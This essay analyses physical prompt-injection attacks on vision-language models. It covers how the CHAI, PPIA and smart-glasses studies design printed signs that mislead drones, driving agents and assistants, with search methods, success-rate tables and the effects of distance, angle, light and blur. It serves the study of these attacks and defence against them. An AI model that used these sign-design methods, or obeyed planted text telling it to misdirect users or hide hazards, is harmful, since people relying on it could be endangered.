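The best text for an attacker to put up depends on which questions people are likely to ask. In an invented example, a false label about a building's exit succeeds in 90% of cases when someone asks for the exit and never otherwise, while a false command to give a fixed reply succeeds in 60% of cases whatever the question. If a third of the questions are about the exit, the label succeeds in 30% of all cases and the command in 60%. The label is better only if more than two thirds of the questions are about the exit. But this calculation leaves out the risk that the command will be noticed, since a person who asks for directions and hears only "No" will probably realise that something is wrong.

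The second average, over questions, matters more for an assistant, whose users can ask anything, than for a driving agent, which may ask its model the same questions about every scene. If the questions are fixed, an attacker needs to learn them only once.

### How CHAI searches for a sign

CHAI, by Burbano and colleagues, handles many images, but the attacker must know the question and be able to query the target model. The search has two stages because there are too many possible signs to try them all. Even with only ten phrases, allowing any letter colour and background colour gives about 2.8 quadrillion combinations.

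In the first stage, a language model proposes short phrases. Burbano and colleagues gave GPT-4 a summary of the task, a description of the vehicle, the target's instructions, the attacker's goal and a word limit. A program draws each phrase in plain, high-contrast colours on several design images, queries the target and records how often the attack works. GPT-4 then receives the earlier phrases with their scores and proposes another. This feedback steers it towards phrases like those that worked and keeps it from repeating itself. The result is a dictionary of candidate phrases, limited to ten in these experiments.

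Access to the instructions matters because GPT-4 can take keywords from them. In one CloudTrack example, the drone was looking for a particular police department's patrol car, and the winning text named that department. An attacker who knew only that the drone was looking for a car could not have chosen that text.

The second stage searches phrases and colours together, using the cross-entropy method. It divides the possible signs into regions and gives each region a probability. The program then draws a batch of signs at random according to these probabilities, tests them on the design images and keeps the best. In its simplest form, the new probability of region j is

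p_j = k_j / k,

where k is the number of signs kept and k_j is how many of them came from region j. The full version also weights each kept sign.

For example, suppose the search is choosing between two phrases, each in light or dark letters. Each of the four combinations starts with a 25% chance of being drawn. If the ten best signs include six with the first phrase in dark letters, three with the second phrase in light letters and one with the first phrase in light letters, the next batch uses probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the fourth combination is no longer drawn. After several rounds, most draws come from the combinations that work best. The search needs only the target model's answers, but it isn't guaranteed to find the best sign.

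Searching phrases and colours together makes sense because a phrase may work only in some colours, as the one-word driving sign did. Burbano and colleagues say an attacker could also vary font, size and position, but in their main experiments they varied only the phrase and colours to save queries.

### Results on new images

For each task, Burbano and colleagues designed the sign on one set of images and tested it on a separate set. The landing test is the most demanding of the three because its design images showed two buildings in one simulated city, while its test images showed buildings in various cities. A randomised flight path varied the drone's position and tilt. In the CloudTrack task, a detector finds the cars in view and a vision-language model decides which one fits the description. The attacker wants the model to accept an ordinary car as the police car. These images also came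 from a simulator. DriveLM is a driving agent that takes six camera images and answers a series of questions about them before choosing an action. Its images were real street photographs from a public dataset.

The table gives attack success rates, with SceneTAP for comparison on the design images.

| Task and model | Design images, no sign | Design images, SceneTAP | Design images, CHAI | New images, no sign | New images, CHAI |
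|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing, GPT-4o | 0% | 6.25% | 68.10% | 0% | 71.38% |
| Landing, InternVL2.5 8B | 15.50% | 26.50% | 66.43% | 21.88% | 52.22% |
| CloudTrack, GPT-4o | 0% | 77.00% | 95.50% | 0% | 95.50% |
| CloudTrack, InternVL2.5 8B | 14.50% | 82.50% | 92.50% | 15.00% | 66.50% |
| DriveLM, GPT-4o | 6.22% | 55.67% | 81.78% | 2.08% | 81.92% |
| DriveLM, InternVL2.5 8B | 29.41% | 47.67% | 54.74% | 33.08% | 51.25% |

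With GPT-4o, the signs worked about as well on new images as on the design images in all three tasks. The exact figure for CloudTrack on the new images is uncertain because the paper gives 95.50%, while the slides that Burbano and colleagues presented in 2026 at SaTML, a conference on secure machine learning, give 91.00%. The sign transferred well by either figure.

The signs transferred less well to new images on InternVL. After subtracting the no-attack rate, the landing sign's effect fell from 51 points on the design images to 30 on the new ones, and the CloudTrack sign's effect fell from 78 points to 52. Burbano and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's more stable results to its better reading, which lets it make out a sign even when the colours don't suit the image. That is plausible, but the results would look similar if the search had fitted InternVL's signs more closely to the design images.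 Testing the same signs in several plain colour schemes on the new images could help distinguish these explanations.

The sets were also small, with over a hundred images in total across three tasks with two sets each. Many of the rates have a spread of 5 to 15 points either way, so differences of a few points between rows of the table mean little. When Burbano and colleagues added simulated rain to the new images, the attack's success rate against InternVL rose by about 10 points in both landing and CloudTrack. Rain is unlikely to make a sign more persuasive, so a good part of that rise may be chance.

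The researchers added all of these signs to the images digitally, at positions they had marked by hand. Separate trials used printed signs on a small robot car.

Averaging over images does not by itself make an attack work everywhere. Burbano and colleagues also optimised an abstract adversarial patch over several landing images, with full access to LLaVA-1.6. It succeeded in 10% of cases when it covered 5.5% of the picture and in 40% when it covered 64%, but a patch that large would be hard to fit on a roof. The target model was different from those in the table, so these results can be compared only roughly with those for readable signs. Still, a model that can read has presumably learned to recognise words at many sizes and against many backgrounds, so an attacker who uses words gets that robustness without having to optimise for it.

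### One sign per image against one sign for all

A comparison in CHAI gives the clearest evidence on fitting a sign to one image. Burbano and colleagues ran the same search for drone landing with GPT-4o, but this time designing a separate sign for each image. They also tested these signs on the new images.

| How the sign was designed | Images used in the design | New images | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
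| A separate sign for each image | 84.35% | 48.44% | −35.91 points |
| One sign for all images | 68.10% | 71.38% | +3.28 points |

(The paper's introduction gives 72.8% instead of 68.10%, apparently from an earlier version of the experiment. With that number, the universal sign loses about one point on new images instead of gaining three, and neither change is larger than the spread.)

GPT-4o never chose the crowded roof when there was no sign, so these rates need no correction for ordinary mistakes. Compared with the sign made for many views, a sign fitted to one exact image did 16 points better on that image and 23 points worse on new images. If all other views are like the new images in this test, the per-image sign is the better choice only when the attacker can predict the exact image at least 59% of the time. That might be possible with a fixed security camera but is unlikely with a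 drone.

The per-image signs still worked on nearly half of the new images, so much of their effect did not depend on the picture and most likely came from the wording. A study that reports only per-image results may overstate how well its signs would work on a street, though they would probably still have some effect there.

This experiment covers one task and one model, and the test images came from a simulator. It would be useful to repeat the experiment with InternVL, whose universal signs did lose some of their effect on new images.

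### Wording, colour and the choice of baseline

Burbano and colleagues also ran an ablation that removed either the dictionary or the colour search. Removing the dictionary weakened the attack more, so the choice of phrase mattered more than the choice of colours. This agrees with Lu and colleagues' finding that changing the meaning of attack text matters more than changing its appearance.

The ablation restricted the version without a dictionary more than the version without a colour search, though. The version without a colour search could still try every phrase in the dictionary, and its plain colours were sensible for any sign. For landing and CloudTrack, the version without a dictionary had to use SceneTAP's word, however badly it suited the task. The ablation thus compares a good phrase in ordinary colours with a poor phrase in good colours. A fairer test of appearance would also include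 poor colours, such as grey on grey.

"Appearance" here also means only colour. A separate experiment on InternVL used the model's internal values to adjust the text's colours, position, rotation and size. It did essentially no better than the ordinary search. Fine adjustments seem to add little once the text is easy to read, but neither experiment shows what happens when the text is hard to read.

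Burbano and colleagues adapted SceneTAP's published code to each of their tasks, and CHAI had the higher average in all six rows of the table. This comparison needs care because Cao and colleagues built SceneTAP for a different purpose. Its text is one to three words long and has to look natural, and its planner never tests the text on the target model. CHAI can query the target repeatedly, and its objective does not reward natural-looking text.

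In Cao and colleagues' own ablation of SceneTAP, moving the text to a more natural place slightly reduced the success rate. Comparisons between CHAI and SceneTAP therefore favor CHAI somewhat, because SceneTAP also has to place its text naturally.

On the other hand, SceneTAP had the advantage of writing a new text for every design image, while CHAI had to use one sign for all of them. CHAI still succeeded more often, which suggests that feedback from the target helps a lot. It is hard to say how much, because CHAI's lead varied so widely. In landing with GPT-4o, it succeeded about eleven times as often as SceneTAP, which is the source of the paper's claim of a tenfold improvement. In driving with InternVL, its lead was 7 points, with a spread of about 13 points on each rate.

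A fairer comparison would give both methods the same number of queries. For instance, SceneTAP could write ten texts, and the researchers could keep the one that worked best on the design images. They could also have tested SceneTAP's texts on the new images. Burbano and colleagues left SceneTAP out of that test because it designs its text for one image at a time, but they did include CHAI's own per-image signs. Their comparison shows that SceneTAP is poor at making a drone land on the wrong roof, but not that scene-coherent text would do badly if optimised for that task with the same feedback.

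### PPIA: attack text for an unknown question

Ling and colleagues designed PPIA (physical prompt injection attack) for an attacker who can neither learn the user's question nor query the target model. Their formal goal is to find the text that works best on average over users' questions. Measuring this would require the questions and the target's answers, so they instead measure how reliably another model reads the text.

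First, a language model writes a large pool of candidates, such as 100. Each is a false command that addresses the system by name and specifies a particular reply or action, regardless of what the user asked.

The name came from a small experiment in which Ling and colleagues gave four models the same name and asked each about a street scene containing a written command. Two models obeyed the command when it included no name, all four when it used their name, and none when it used a different name. However, the text with the wrong name told the model to obey if it had that name, so a model that carried on with its task was doing what the text implied. The experiment is therefore better evidence that using the right name helps the attack than that a wrong name protects the system.

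To rank the candidates, a program puts each one on an everyday object such as a paper bag and inserts the object into a scene at random positions, sizes and angles. A stand-in model, such as Llama 3.2 11B Vision, then reads the text. The score is the cross-entropy between what the model reads and what the text says (CHAI's search method shares the name but does something else):

L = −Σ_b log p(x_b | x_1, ..., x_{b−1}).

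Here x_b is the b-th token, a word or piece of a word, and p is the probability the stand-in assigns to the correct token given the earlier ones. The program averages L over the random insertions and picks the text with the lowest average. If the stand-in assigns each of three tokens a probability of 0.9, L is 0.32. If one of those probabilities falls to 0.1, L rises to 2.51, so one improbable token can keep a text from being chosen.

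The score adds up the tokens without dividing by their number, so ten tokens at 0.9 each score 1.05, which is worse than the score for three tokens that are no easier to read. Also, if the stand-in reads fewer tokens than the text contains, the program compares only the part that overlaps. A stand-in that reads the first words correctly and misses the rest could therefore give the text too good a score.

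A model may also read a command perfectly and still ignore it. Ling and colleagues checked the ranking by trying 100 texts in various scenes on ten models, and texts with lower cross-entropy tended to succeed more often. Since all of these texts were commands of much the same kind, the check shows that legibility helps in choosing among commands, but not that any legible text would work.

The choice of location also uses a stand-in, the CLIP attention map described above. That map does not depend on the question, so it cannot show which parts of the image a model would attend to when answering a particular question.

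### PPIA's results on ten models

Ling and colleagues tested PPIA in two simulators, Embodied City for outdoor scenes and Habitat for indoor ones. They wrote over 100 user requests of three kinds: questions about the scene, requests for a plan (such as how to inspect a window), and requests for directions. The table shows the success rates in percent.

| Model | Questions: city | Questions: indoor | Planning: city | Planning: indoor | Navigation: city | Navigation: indoor |
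|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92 | 95 | 88 | 92 | 98 | 90 |
| GPT-4o mini | 20 | 76 | 92 | 95 | 95 | 96 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 98 | 98 | 72 | 87 | 98 | 93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72 | 75 | 88 | 56 | 98 | 86 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24 | 32 | 16 | 35 | 31 | 29 |
| Gemini 1 Pro (latest) | 80 | 98 | 96 | 97 | 98 | 98 |
| Gemini 1 Pro 002 | 98 | 98 | 98 | 97 | 98 | 98 |
| Gemini 1 Flash (latest) | 88 | 98 | 98 | 95 | 98 | 96 |
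| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 64 | 73 | 52 | 67 | 44 | 79 |
| Llama 3.2 90B Vision | 92 | 76 | 72 | 64 | 73 | 71 |

The attack succeeded at least 70% of the time in 47 of the 60 cells, even though its designers had never tested the text against the user's request. The three Gemini models almost always followed the commands.

The attacks succeeded least often against Claude 3.5 Haiku, with rates between 16% and 35%. Ling and colleagues suggest that it was worse at reading text in images than the other models. If so, improving its reading would remove its resistance. The 20% rate against GPT-4o mini on outdoor questions is harder to explain. Poor reading is unlikely to be the reason, because attacks on the same model succeeded 76% of the time on indoor questions and at least 92% of the time on the other tasks.

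The rates may overstate how often the attack controlled the model, because a trial counts as a success if the target word appears anywhere in the output. A model that warned its user about a sign telling it to say "stop" would count as a successful attack. Li and Chen avoid this by sorting answers into four groups: the model follows the text, its interpretation of the scene shifts towards the text, it only reports the text, or it shows no trace of it. They count only the first two as successes.

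There is also no baseline for how often the models give the target answer without an attack. For a strange reply to a question about traffic lights, that rate would presumably be close to zero. It could be much higher in navigation, where a command such as "stop" can also be an ordinary answer. Oddly, 16 of the 60 results are exactly 98% and none is higher, so small differences near the top are not worth interpreting.

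The language of the command strongly affected how often some models followed it. GPT-4o followed English text in 95% of cases and Chinese, French or Spanish text in 87 to 88%. For GPT-4 Turbo, the rate fell from 98% in English to between 19% and 24% in the other languages. An attacker who wrote the command in another language to hide it from passers-by would have needed to know which model would process it.

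### Guessing the questions from the place

An attacker who doesn't know the exact question can still guess likely ones from the scene. People at the top of a staircase often want to know whether the way ahead is safe, and people under an exit sign often want to know which way to go. *Devil in the Lens* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of smart glasses, assumes an attacker who knows the type of scene and averages success over the questions people are likely to ask there.

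GPT-5.2 writes candidate texts of at most 15 words for each type of scene. A program puts each text below a clean picture of such a scene, asks a model a set of likely questions and keeps the texts that succeed most often. Unlike PPIA's reading test, this screening measures whether a text misleads the model. But it requires a model to query, and because the text sits below the picture, it gives little evidence of how the text would work on a wall.

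Some of the texts dictate an answer only if the user asks about a certain topic, such as the stairs. The model can answer other questions as usual, so the user has less reason to become suspicious than if it were told to give the same reply to everything.

Li and colleagues then printed the texts, placed them in real rooms and photographed them with smart glasses. The table shows success rates for five of the twelve models, on four of the six tasks, in bright light and within two metres.

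| Model | Refuses to analyse the scene | Gives the wrong exit direction | Misses a hazard | Describes a person negatively |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 69.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 23.0% | 88.4% | 76.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.8% | 53.8% | 0% | 92.3% |
| GPT-4o | 34.6% | 0% | 61.5% | 53.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.3% | 0% | 23.0% | 0% |

Across the twelve models and six tasks, a third of the 72 success rates were zero and fewer than a quarter were above 50%. Nearly all the rates are multiples of 1/26, which suggests 26 trials for each model on each task, so Gemini 3 Flash's 3.8% is probably a single success. Li and colleagues also don't report rates without an attack, although their criterion for success is stricter than PPIA's. For example, a wrong exit direction counts only if the model does not openly attribute its answer to the text.

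These results vary much more than PPIA's, and the two studies differ in too many ways to say why. The models here are mostly newer, the images are photographs instead of simulations, and many of the tasks require a specific false statement instead of a fixed word. Even so, Gemini 3 Flash hardly ever followed text telling it to refuse to analyse a scene, but nearly always followed text telling it to describe a person negatively. An attacker who chose a text by its average over many questions would still have to guess which model the glasses used.

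## How distance, camera angle, lighting and blur change the result

To learn which views make a sign fail, a reader needs tests that change one viewing condition at a time, not only average rates like those for CHAI and PPIA. Researchers first debated the effects of these conditions on attacks that did not depend on reading, and their debate helps explain why readable words are harder to disrupt.

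### Why fine pixel patterns fail when the camera moves

A pixel attack is calculated for one exact grid of pixels. If someone prints the altered image and photographs it, the printer shifts the colours and the camera samples the print on a different grid. From further away, each camera pixel averages a larger patch of paper, so detail finer than that patch is lost.

Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (July 2017) that a moving vehicle's changing view of a sign largely protects it from these attacks. They printed altered pictures of stop signs on A4 paper, photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, and tested them on YOLO, a detector (a program that finds objects in a whole picture). One attack cut detection to 45% of the rate for unaltered prints at 0.5 metres, but had almost no effect at 1.5 metres, where the figure was 96%.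 The most effective distance seemed to depend on the pattern. A coarser pattern, made to fool a sign classifier, worked better at 1.5 metres, where it cut recognition to 23% of the normal rate, compared with 70% at 0.5 metres.

Two other groups showed in the same month that a pattern could work over a range of views. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. They had full access to the target classifier and computed the sticker design from images of signs at many distances and angles. They photographed the sign from 15 positions, between 1.5 and 12 metres away and up to 60 degrees to the side. One design made the classifier report a 45 mph speed limit in all 15 photographs and in 84.8% of the frames sampled from a drive-by video. But the researchers had cropped each picture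 around the sign by hand, and the rate fell to 70% with looser cropping.

A second design imitated graffiti of the words "love" and "hate". It succeeded at 10 of the 15 positions, including all seven at 4.6 metres or farther, but failed at four of the five positions nearest the sign. The classifier could only distinguish 17 kinds of road sign, so the meaning of the words can't have mattered. By contrast, an attack that depends on a model reading the text should not fail when the camera moves closer, as long as the whole text stays in view.

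According to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), Lu's group replied in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) that the stickers fooled a classifier but not the best detectors. Within two months, in December, Lu, Sibai and Fabry's *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017) presented physical objects that did fool detectors, although the patterns had to be large.

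No study has settled how viewing conditions affect attacks across all systems. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested published attacks on commercial sign-recognition systems. Some attacks worked every time against a particular function, but overall success was much lower than expected. One likely reason is that many commercial systems keep a sign in memory once they detect it, so a few wrong frames matter less. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé, 2026) still describes sign-recognition networks as vulnerable to printed patches, shadows and natural light. *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports a camouflage pattern that caused driving systems built on vision-language models to give wrong commands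 when it was seen from a range of viewpoints.

### Optimising a pattern over many views

The second group to answer Lu's first paper gave the method its general form. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, called it expectation over transformation. Let x be the original picture or surface, x′ the altered one, and t a change such as a rotation, a shift in brightness or a new camera position. The attacker chooses a range T of such changes and looks for the x′ with the highest value of

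E[ log P(y | t(x′)) ] − λ E[ d(t(x′), t(x)) ],

where E is the average over changes t drawn at random from T. P(y | t(x′)) is the probability that the classifier gives the attacker's label y after the change, d measures how different the altered object looks from the original, and λ sets how much that difference counts against it.

The logarithm penalizes patterns that work poorly from some views. Suppose one pattern produces the target label with probability 0.99 from the front and 0.45 from the side, while another produces it with probability 0.70 from both. The first has the higher average probability, 0.72 against 0.70, but its average logarithm is lower, −0.40 against −0.36, so the method selects the second. CHAI's search only counts successes, so it does not favor patterns that work evenly across views.

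Athalye and colleagues used the method to 3D-print a turtle that a standard classifier labelled a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs from many viewpoints. The classifier labelled a baseball an espresso in 59 of 100. The wider the range of changes an object had to withstand, the more the researchers generally had to alter its surface.

### Why letters survive better

Attackers don't need expectation over transformation to make ordinary lettering readable under varied conditions. Letters on signs already have thick strokes and strong contrast so that people can read them from a distance, at a slant and in bad light. Models learn to read from photographs taken under many of these conditions, and developers then work to improve this skill. Alibaba Cloud advertises that Qwen3-VL reads poorly lit, blurred and tilted text more reliably than its predecessor. This helps someone who wants a menu translated,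 but it also lets the model read an attacker's sign from a wider range of views.

In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) used controlled conditions to measure the limit of models' ability to read text in images. They drew 1,000 harmful requests as black text on white images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, told four models to follow the instructions in the image, and counted how often the models complied. Because the texts were not printed or photographed, and a model could read a request and still refuse it, the changes in compliance rates are more informative here than the rates themselves.

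| Font size | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral Large 3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 pixels | 0.3% | 1.2% | 15.0% | 23.9% |
| 8 pixels | 3.5% | 10.5% | 67.9% | 40.8% |
| 10 pixels | 6.4% | 21.6% | 73.5% | 43.1% |
| 20 pixels | 7.7% | 16.4% | 73.8% | 48.2% |
| 28 pixels | 5.7% | 18.0% | 74.5% | 46.0% |

Success rises steeply as the text grows from 6 to 10 pixels. Once a model can read the text, making it nearly three times as large does little to increase success.

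The researchers also altered the 20-pixel images. Moderate blur, noise, inverted colours and halved contrast changed the results only slightly, but heavy blur cut Mistral's rate from 74.5% to 26.7% and Claude's from 18.0% to 0.7%. Rotating the text by 30 degrees halved Mistral's rate but left GPT-4o's at about 6%. Claude's rate fell from 18.0% to 8.3% with rotation, a slightly larger relative loss than Mistral's, although Balakrishnan and colleagues group Claude with GPT-4o as less affected.

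They suggest predicting these losses without querying the target model, by measuring the distance between the vectors that a separate CLIP-like model gives the picture and the original text. Across the twelve font sizes tested, a greater distance went with lower success on all four models, with correlations between −0.71 and −0.93. This is weak evidence that the method can predict losses, because there are only twelve points, most of them lie on a plateau, and much of the correlation may come from the two smallest sizes.

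### How large the sign is in the picture

For a small sign near the centre of the picture, its width and height in pixels are approximately

w = f W cos(θ) / d and h = f H / d.

W and H are the sign's real width and height, d is its distance from the camera, θ is the viewpoint angle, and f is the camera's focal length in pixels. The sign's area in the image is its projected width times its projected height, so it falls with the square of the distance.

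| Camera position | Width | Height | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m, from the front | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 m, from the front | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1 m, at 45 degrees | 0.71 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 1 m, at 60 degrees | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |

In-plane rotation changes none of these values. If it makes an attack fail, the cause must be something other than size.

The formula also shows why a distance in metres means little without the letter size and the camera's focal length. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, letters 5 centimetres high are 50 pixels high at 1 metre and 10 pixels high at 5 metres. A wide-angle camera with half that focal length reduces them to 10 pixels at 2.5 metres. A limit of roughly 10 pixels can therefore correspond to very different distances, which become shorter if the system shrinks the image before the model receives it.

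### PPIA in the simulator

Ling and colleagues first tested PPIA's false commands under changing views in their two simulators. The table gives the average attack success rate over six models, with the lowest and highest model's rates in brackets. Size is the share of the picture that the object carrying the text takes up.

| Condition | City | Indoor |
|---|---|---|
| Size 13%, upright, from the front | 90% (72–98) | 97% (93–98) |
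| Size 9% | 55% (22–98) | 92% (69–98) |
| Size 5% | 32% (0–84) | 44% (17–73) |
| Size 3% | 2% (0–8) | 15% (0–38) |
| In-plane rotation 10° | 79% (68–98) | 83% (65–98) |
| In-plane rotation 20° | 74% (68–84) | 65% (51–75) |
| In-plane rotation 45° | 47% (36–61) | 48% (34–65) |
| Viewpoint angle 20° | 84% (61–98) | 95% (86–98) |
| Viewpoint angle 45° | 56% (23–74) | 73% (52–88) |
| Viewpoint angle 60° | 41% (5–61) | 54% (12–76) |

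Reducing the object from 13% to 3% of the picture is equivalent to moving the camera about twice as far away. In the city, this cut the share of trials in which GPT-4o followed the text from 92% to 8%, so a sign can stop working abruptly as the camera moves back. The drop came at different sizes for different models. When the object filled 5% of the picture in the city, GPT-4o still followed the text in 84% of trials and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in none.

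Rotating the text cut average attack success by about half, although the letters stayed the same size and volunteers gave them full marks for readability even at 45 degrees. Ling and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty with rotated text. Balakrishnan and colleagues also found a drop in three of their four models, which is consistent with this explanation.

A rough check of the simulation results gives mixed evidence on whether size explains the effect of angle. The rates at 0 degrees are the same as those for the object covering 13% of the picture, so the angle test probably used that size. Turning the object by 45 degrees would reduce its coverage to about 9%. In the city, the average rate at 45 degrees is almost the same as for the 9% object. Indoors, it is 19 points lower, and all six models had lower rates with the turned object than with the smaller one.

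### PPIA in real places

For the physical tests, Ling and colleagues mounted cameras on a small ground vehicle and sent the pictures to the models, which had to choose navigation actions.

| Condition | GPT-4o | Average of six models | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 93% | 93% | 81–99% |
| 2 m | 91% | 90% | 67–98% |
| 3 m | 82% | 77% | 50–89% |
| 4 m | 70% | 60% | 36–71% |
| 5 m | 36% | 23% | 5–36% |
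| Viewpoint angle 0° | 93% | 92% | 67–99% |
| Viewpoint angle 20° | 90% | 91% | 67–99% |
| Viewpoint angle 45° | 69% | 71% | 53–82% |
| Viewpoint angle 60° | 12% | 15% | 3–31% |
| Day | 98% | 91% | 61–100% |
| Dusk | 98% | 89% | 62–98% |
| Night | 95% | 86% | 55–97% |
| Little blur | 93% | 92% | 67–99% |
| Moderate blur | 78% | 77% | 64–82% |
| Strong blur | 30% | 41% | 25–55% |

Ling and colleagues conclude that the attack remains highly robust to viewpoint in the real world. The table supports this up to 20 degrees, where the average success rate fell by less than a point, and partly supports it at 45 degrees. At 60 degrees, the attack failed in at least 69% of trials on every model. Some of the remaining successes may not be due to the sign, since "stop" was one of the available actions and there is no baseline rate without the attack to subtract.

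The number of trials behind each percentage is also unknown. Llama 3.2 90B's rate varied even across the conditions that should have been easiest. It was 61% by day, 67% from the front and 81% at 1 metre. Differences of 10 or 20 points between separate tests may therefore not be due to the condition being tested, but the drop between 45 and 60 degrees is larger, at least 39 points for every model.

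### Why 60 degrees costs more than distance

Moving GPT-4o's camera from 1 metre to 2 metres away halved the text's width and height in the image, and the success rate fell from 93% to 91%. Turning the text to 60 degrees halved only its width, but the success rate fell to 12%. If both tests used similar distances, size alone cannot explain the drop at 60 degrees.

Ling and colleagues do not state the camera's distance in the angle test, but it was probably within about 2 metres, because GPT-4o's frontal rate was 93%, the same as at 1 metre and well above the 82% at 3 metres. If the camera was at 2 metres, text turned by 60 degrees would have looked as narrow as frontal text at 4 metres, but twice as tall. GPT-4o still followed the text in 70% of trials at 4 metres. Like GPT-4o, the other five models followed the text more often at 4 metres (36% to 71%) than at 60 degrees (3% to 31%).

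Something else about an oblique view must matter. Letters squeezed to half their width may look unlike most of the writing a model saw in training. On a real object, a fold can hide part of a word, and shiny paper reflects more light at a steep angle. These problems might also explain why the same 60 degrees had much less effect in the simulators. A model may also be able to read the text but treat it as less relevant because it isn't facing the camera. A simple test would be to have each model copy out the text at every angle. If a model copied the text correctly at 60 degrees but didn't follow it, poor reading would not be the cause.

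Asking people how readable the text is cannot replace testing the model. Volunteers rated the text's readability 3 out of 5 at night, at 4 metres and at 60 degrees, but the success rates for GPT-4o in those conditions were 95%, 70% and 12%, respectively.

Which angles matter in practice depends on how the camera moves past the text. If a notice is 3 metres to the side of a car's path and faces the oncoming traffic, the viewpoint angle is 14 degrees when the car is 12 metres short of it and 31 degrees at 5 metres. On a wall parallel to the road, the same notice would be at 76 degrees and then 59 degrees. A forward-facing camera would see such a wall poster at close to 60 degrees or more for most of the approach, while a pedestrian with smart glasses could turn and look straight at it. The result at 60 degrees is thus reassuring for some signs and cameras, but it doesn't apply to a sign that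 faces the camera.

### Light and blur

Night lowered PPIA's average success by only 5 points. This is less surprising than it sounds, because dimming the light affects the paper and the ink equally. If white paper reflects 80% of the light that falls on it and black ink 5%, the contrast between them is

(0.80 − 0.05) / (0.80 + 0.05) = 0.88,

however bright the lamp is. A camera can compensate for low light with a longer exposure or by amplifying the signal. The results of Balakrishnan and colleagues fit this picture, since neither added noise nor halved contrast made much difference to text that was large enough to read.

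Ling and colleagues report lighting by time of day (11 am, 6 pm and 9 pm), not measured brightness. Streets and corridors are usually lit at 9 pm, so the test shows that the attack survives ordinary evening light, but not whether it would work on an unlit road.

Blur did more damage. In these tests it came from moving the vehicle over smooth indoor flooring, then brick and stone, then uneven grass. Changing the ground also changed the scene, which may explain some of the difference. Still, more blur would plausibly do more damage, because it mixes neighbouring strokes together. If a camera moves sideways at speed v during an exposure of length e, the blur in pixels is about f v e / d, where f is the focal length in pixels and d is the distance to the sign. At 1 metre per second, with an exposure of a fiftieth of a second and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a sign 2 metres away is smeared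 over 10 pixels. Letters 5 centimetres high would be only 25 pixels high at that distance.

Darkness often calls for longer exposures, which increase motion blur, so night and movement together could make a sign much harder to read than either does alone. Ling and colleagues changed one factor at a time, so their table doesn't show the combined effect. Subtracting the separate losses would also be a poor way to estimate it. If reading fails past a threshold, a sign might stay readable with added distance or blur alone but become unreadable with both.

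### The smart-glasses photographs

Li and colleagues designed texts for likely questions in each type of scene and took more than 200 photographs with Meta smart glasses in real indoor settings. They photographed the text from 1 to 2.5 metres away, from the front and from 45 degrees, in bright and dim light. These are the results for five of the twelve models, with the average for all twelve. Each rate combines the six tasks.

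| Model | 1 m | 1.5 m | 2 m | 2.5 m | Bright | Dim | Front | 45° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 66.7% | 61.9% | 50.0% | 28.6% | 55.4% | 48.2% | 61.2% | 51.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.0% | 46.8% | 42.9% | 28.6% | 48.2% | 39.3% | 43.8% | 41.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.5% | 31.0% | 31.0% | 29.7% | 35.7% | 33.9% | 36.6% | 28.6% |
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 23.8% | 4.8% | 0% | 17.9% | 12.5% | 15.2% | 10.7% |
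| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.3% | 19.0% | 0% | 0% | 8.9% | 5.4% | 8.9% | 7.1% |
| Average of twelve | 27% | 25% | 17% | 13% | 22% | 20% | 22% | 19% |

Distance had the largest effect. The average halved between 1 and 2.5 metres, while dim light and the oblique view each lowered it by about 3 points. This ranking holds only for the ranges tested. Distance increased 2.5-fold, but the angle never exceeded 45 degrees, and PPIA collapsed between 45 and 60 degrees.

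Most of the rates for distance are multiples of 1/42, which suggests 42 photographs at each distance. On that assumption, the 95% confidence interval for Qwen3-VL-235B runs from 52% to 79% at 1 metre and from 17% to 44% at 2.5 metres. The intervals do not overlap, so the drop is very probably real. GPT-4o's zero at 2.5 metres is compatible with a true rate of up to 8%. For lighting, there appear to have been 56 photographs in each condition, and Qwen3-VL-235B's 7-point difference has a margin of error of about 18 points. Photographs taken in the same room resemble one another, so all these margins are probably too narrow.

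The effect of angle on Qwen3-VL-235B is even less certain. For most of the models, the published rates fit a set of 168 photographs, with 56 taken from the front in bright light, 56 from the front in dim light and 56 from the side. If Qwen3-VL-235B's results came from the same set, its rates in bright and dim light imply a frontal rate of 51.8%, the same as its rate from the side, rather than the published 61.2%.

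Li and colleagues also tried text in four positions in the scene. The averages for these positions differed by at most 6 points. Each position seems to have had only 14 photographs, so one photograph changes a model's rate by 7 points.

Some of the texts were in fluorescent ink, which is visible only under ultraviolet light. The main results group these texts with ordinary print, so they cannot show how well the ink works.

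### Why two studies of printed text disagree so widely

Both studies tested GPT-4o on printed text at 2 metres, but Ling and colleagues report 91% success and Li and colleagues report 4.8%. Part of the gap arises because the studies define success differently. Suppose someone asks where the exit is. It is on the left, and the attacker wants the model to say "right". The answers below are invented for illustration.

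| Answer | Contains the target word (Ling and colleagues) | False claim not attributed to the sign (Li and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| "The exit is on the right." | Success | Success |
| "A notice here gives the exit as right." | Success | Failure |
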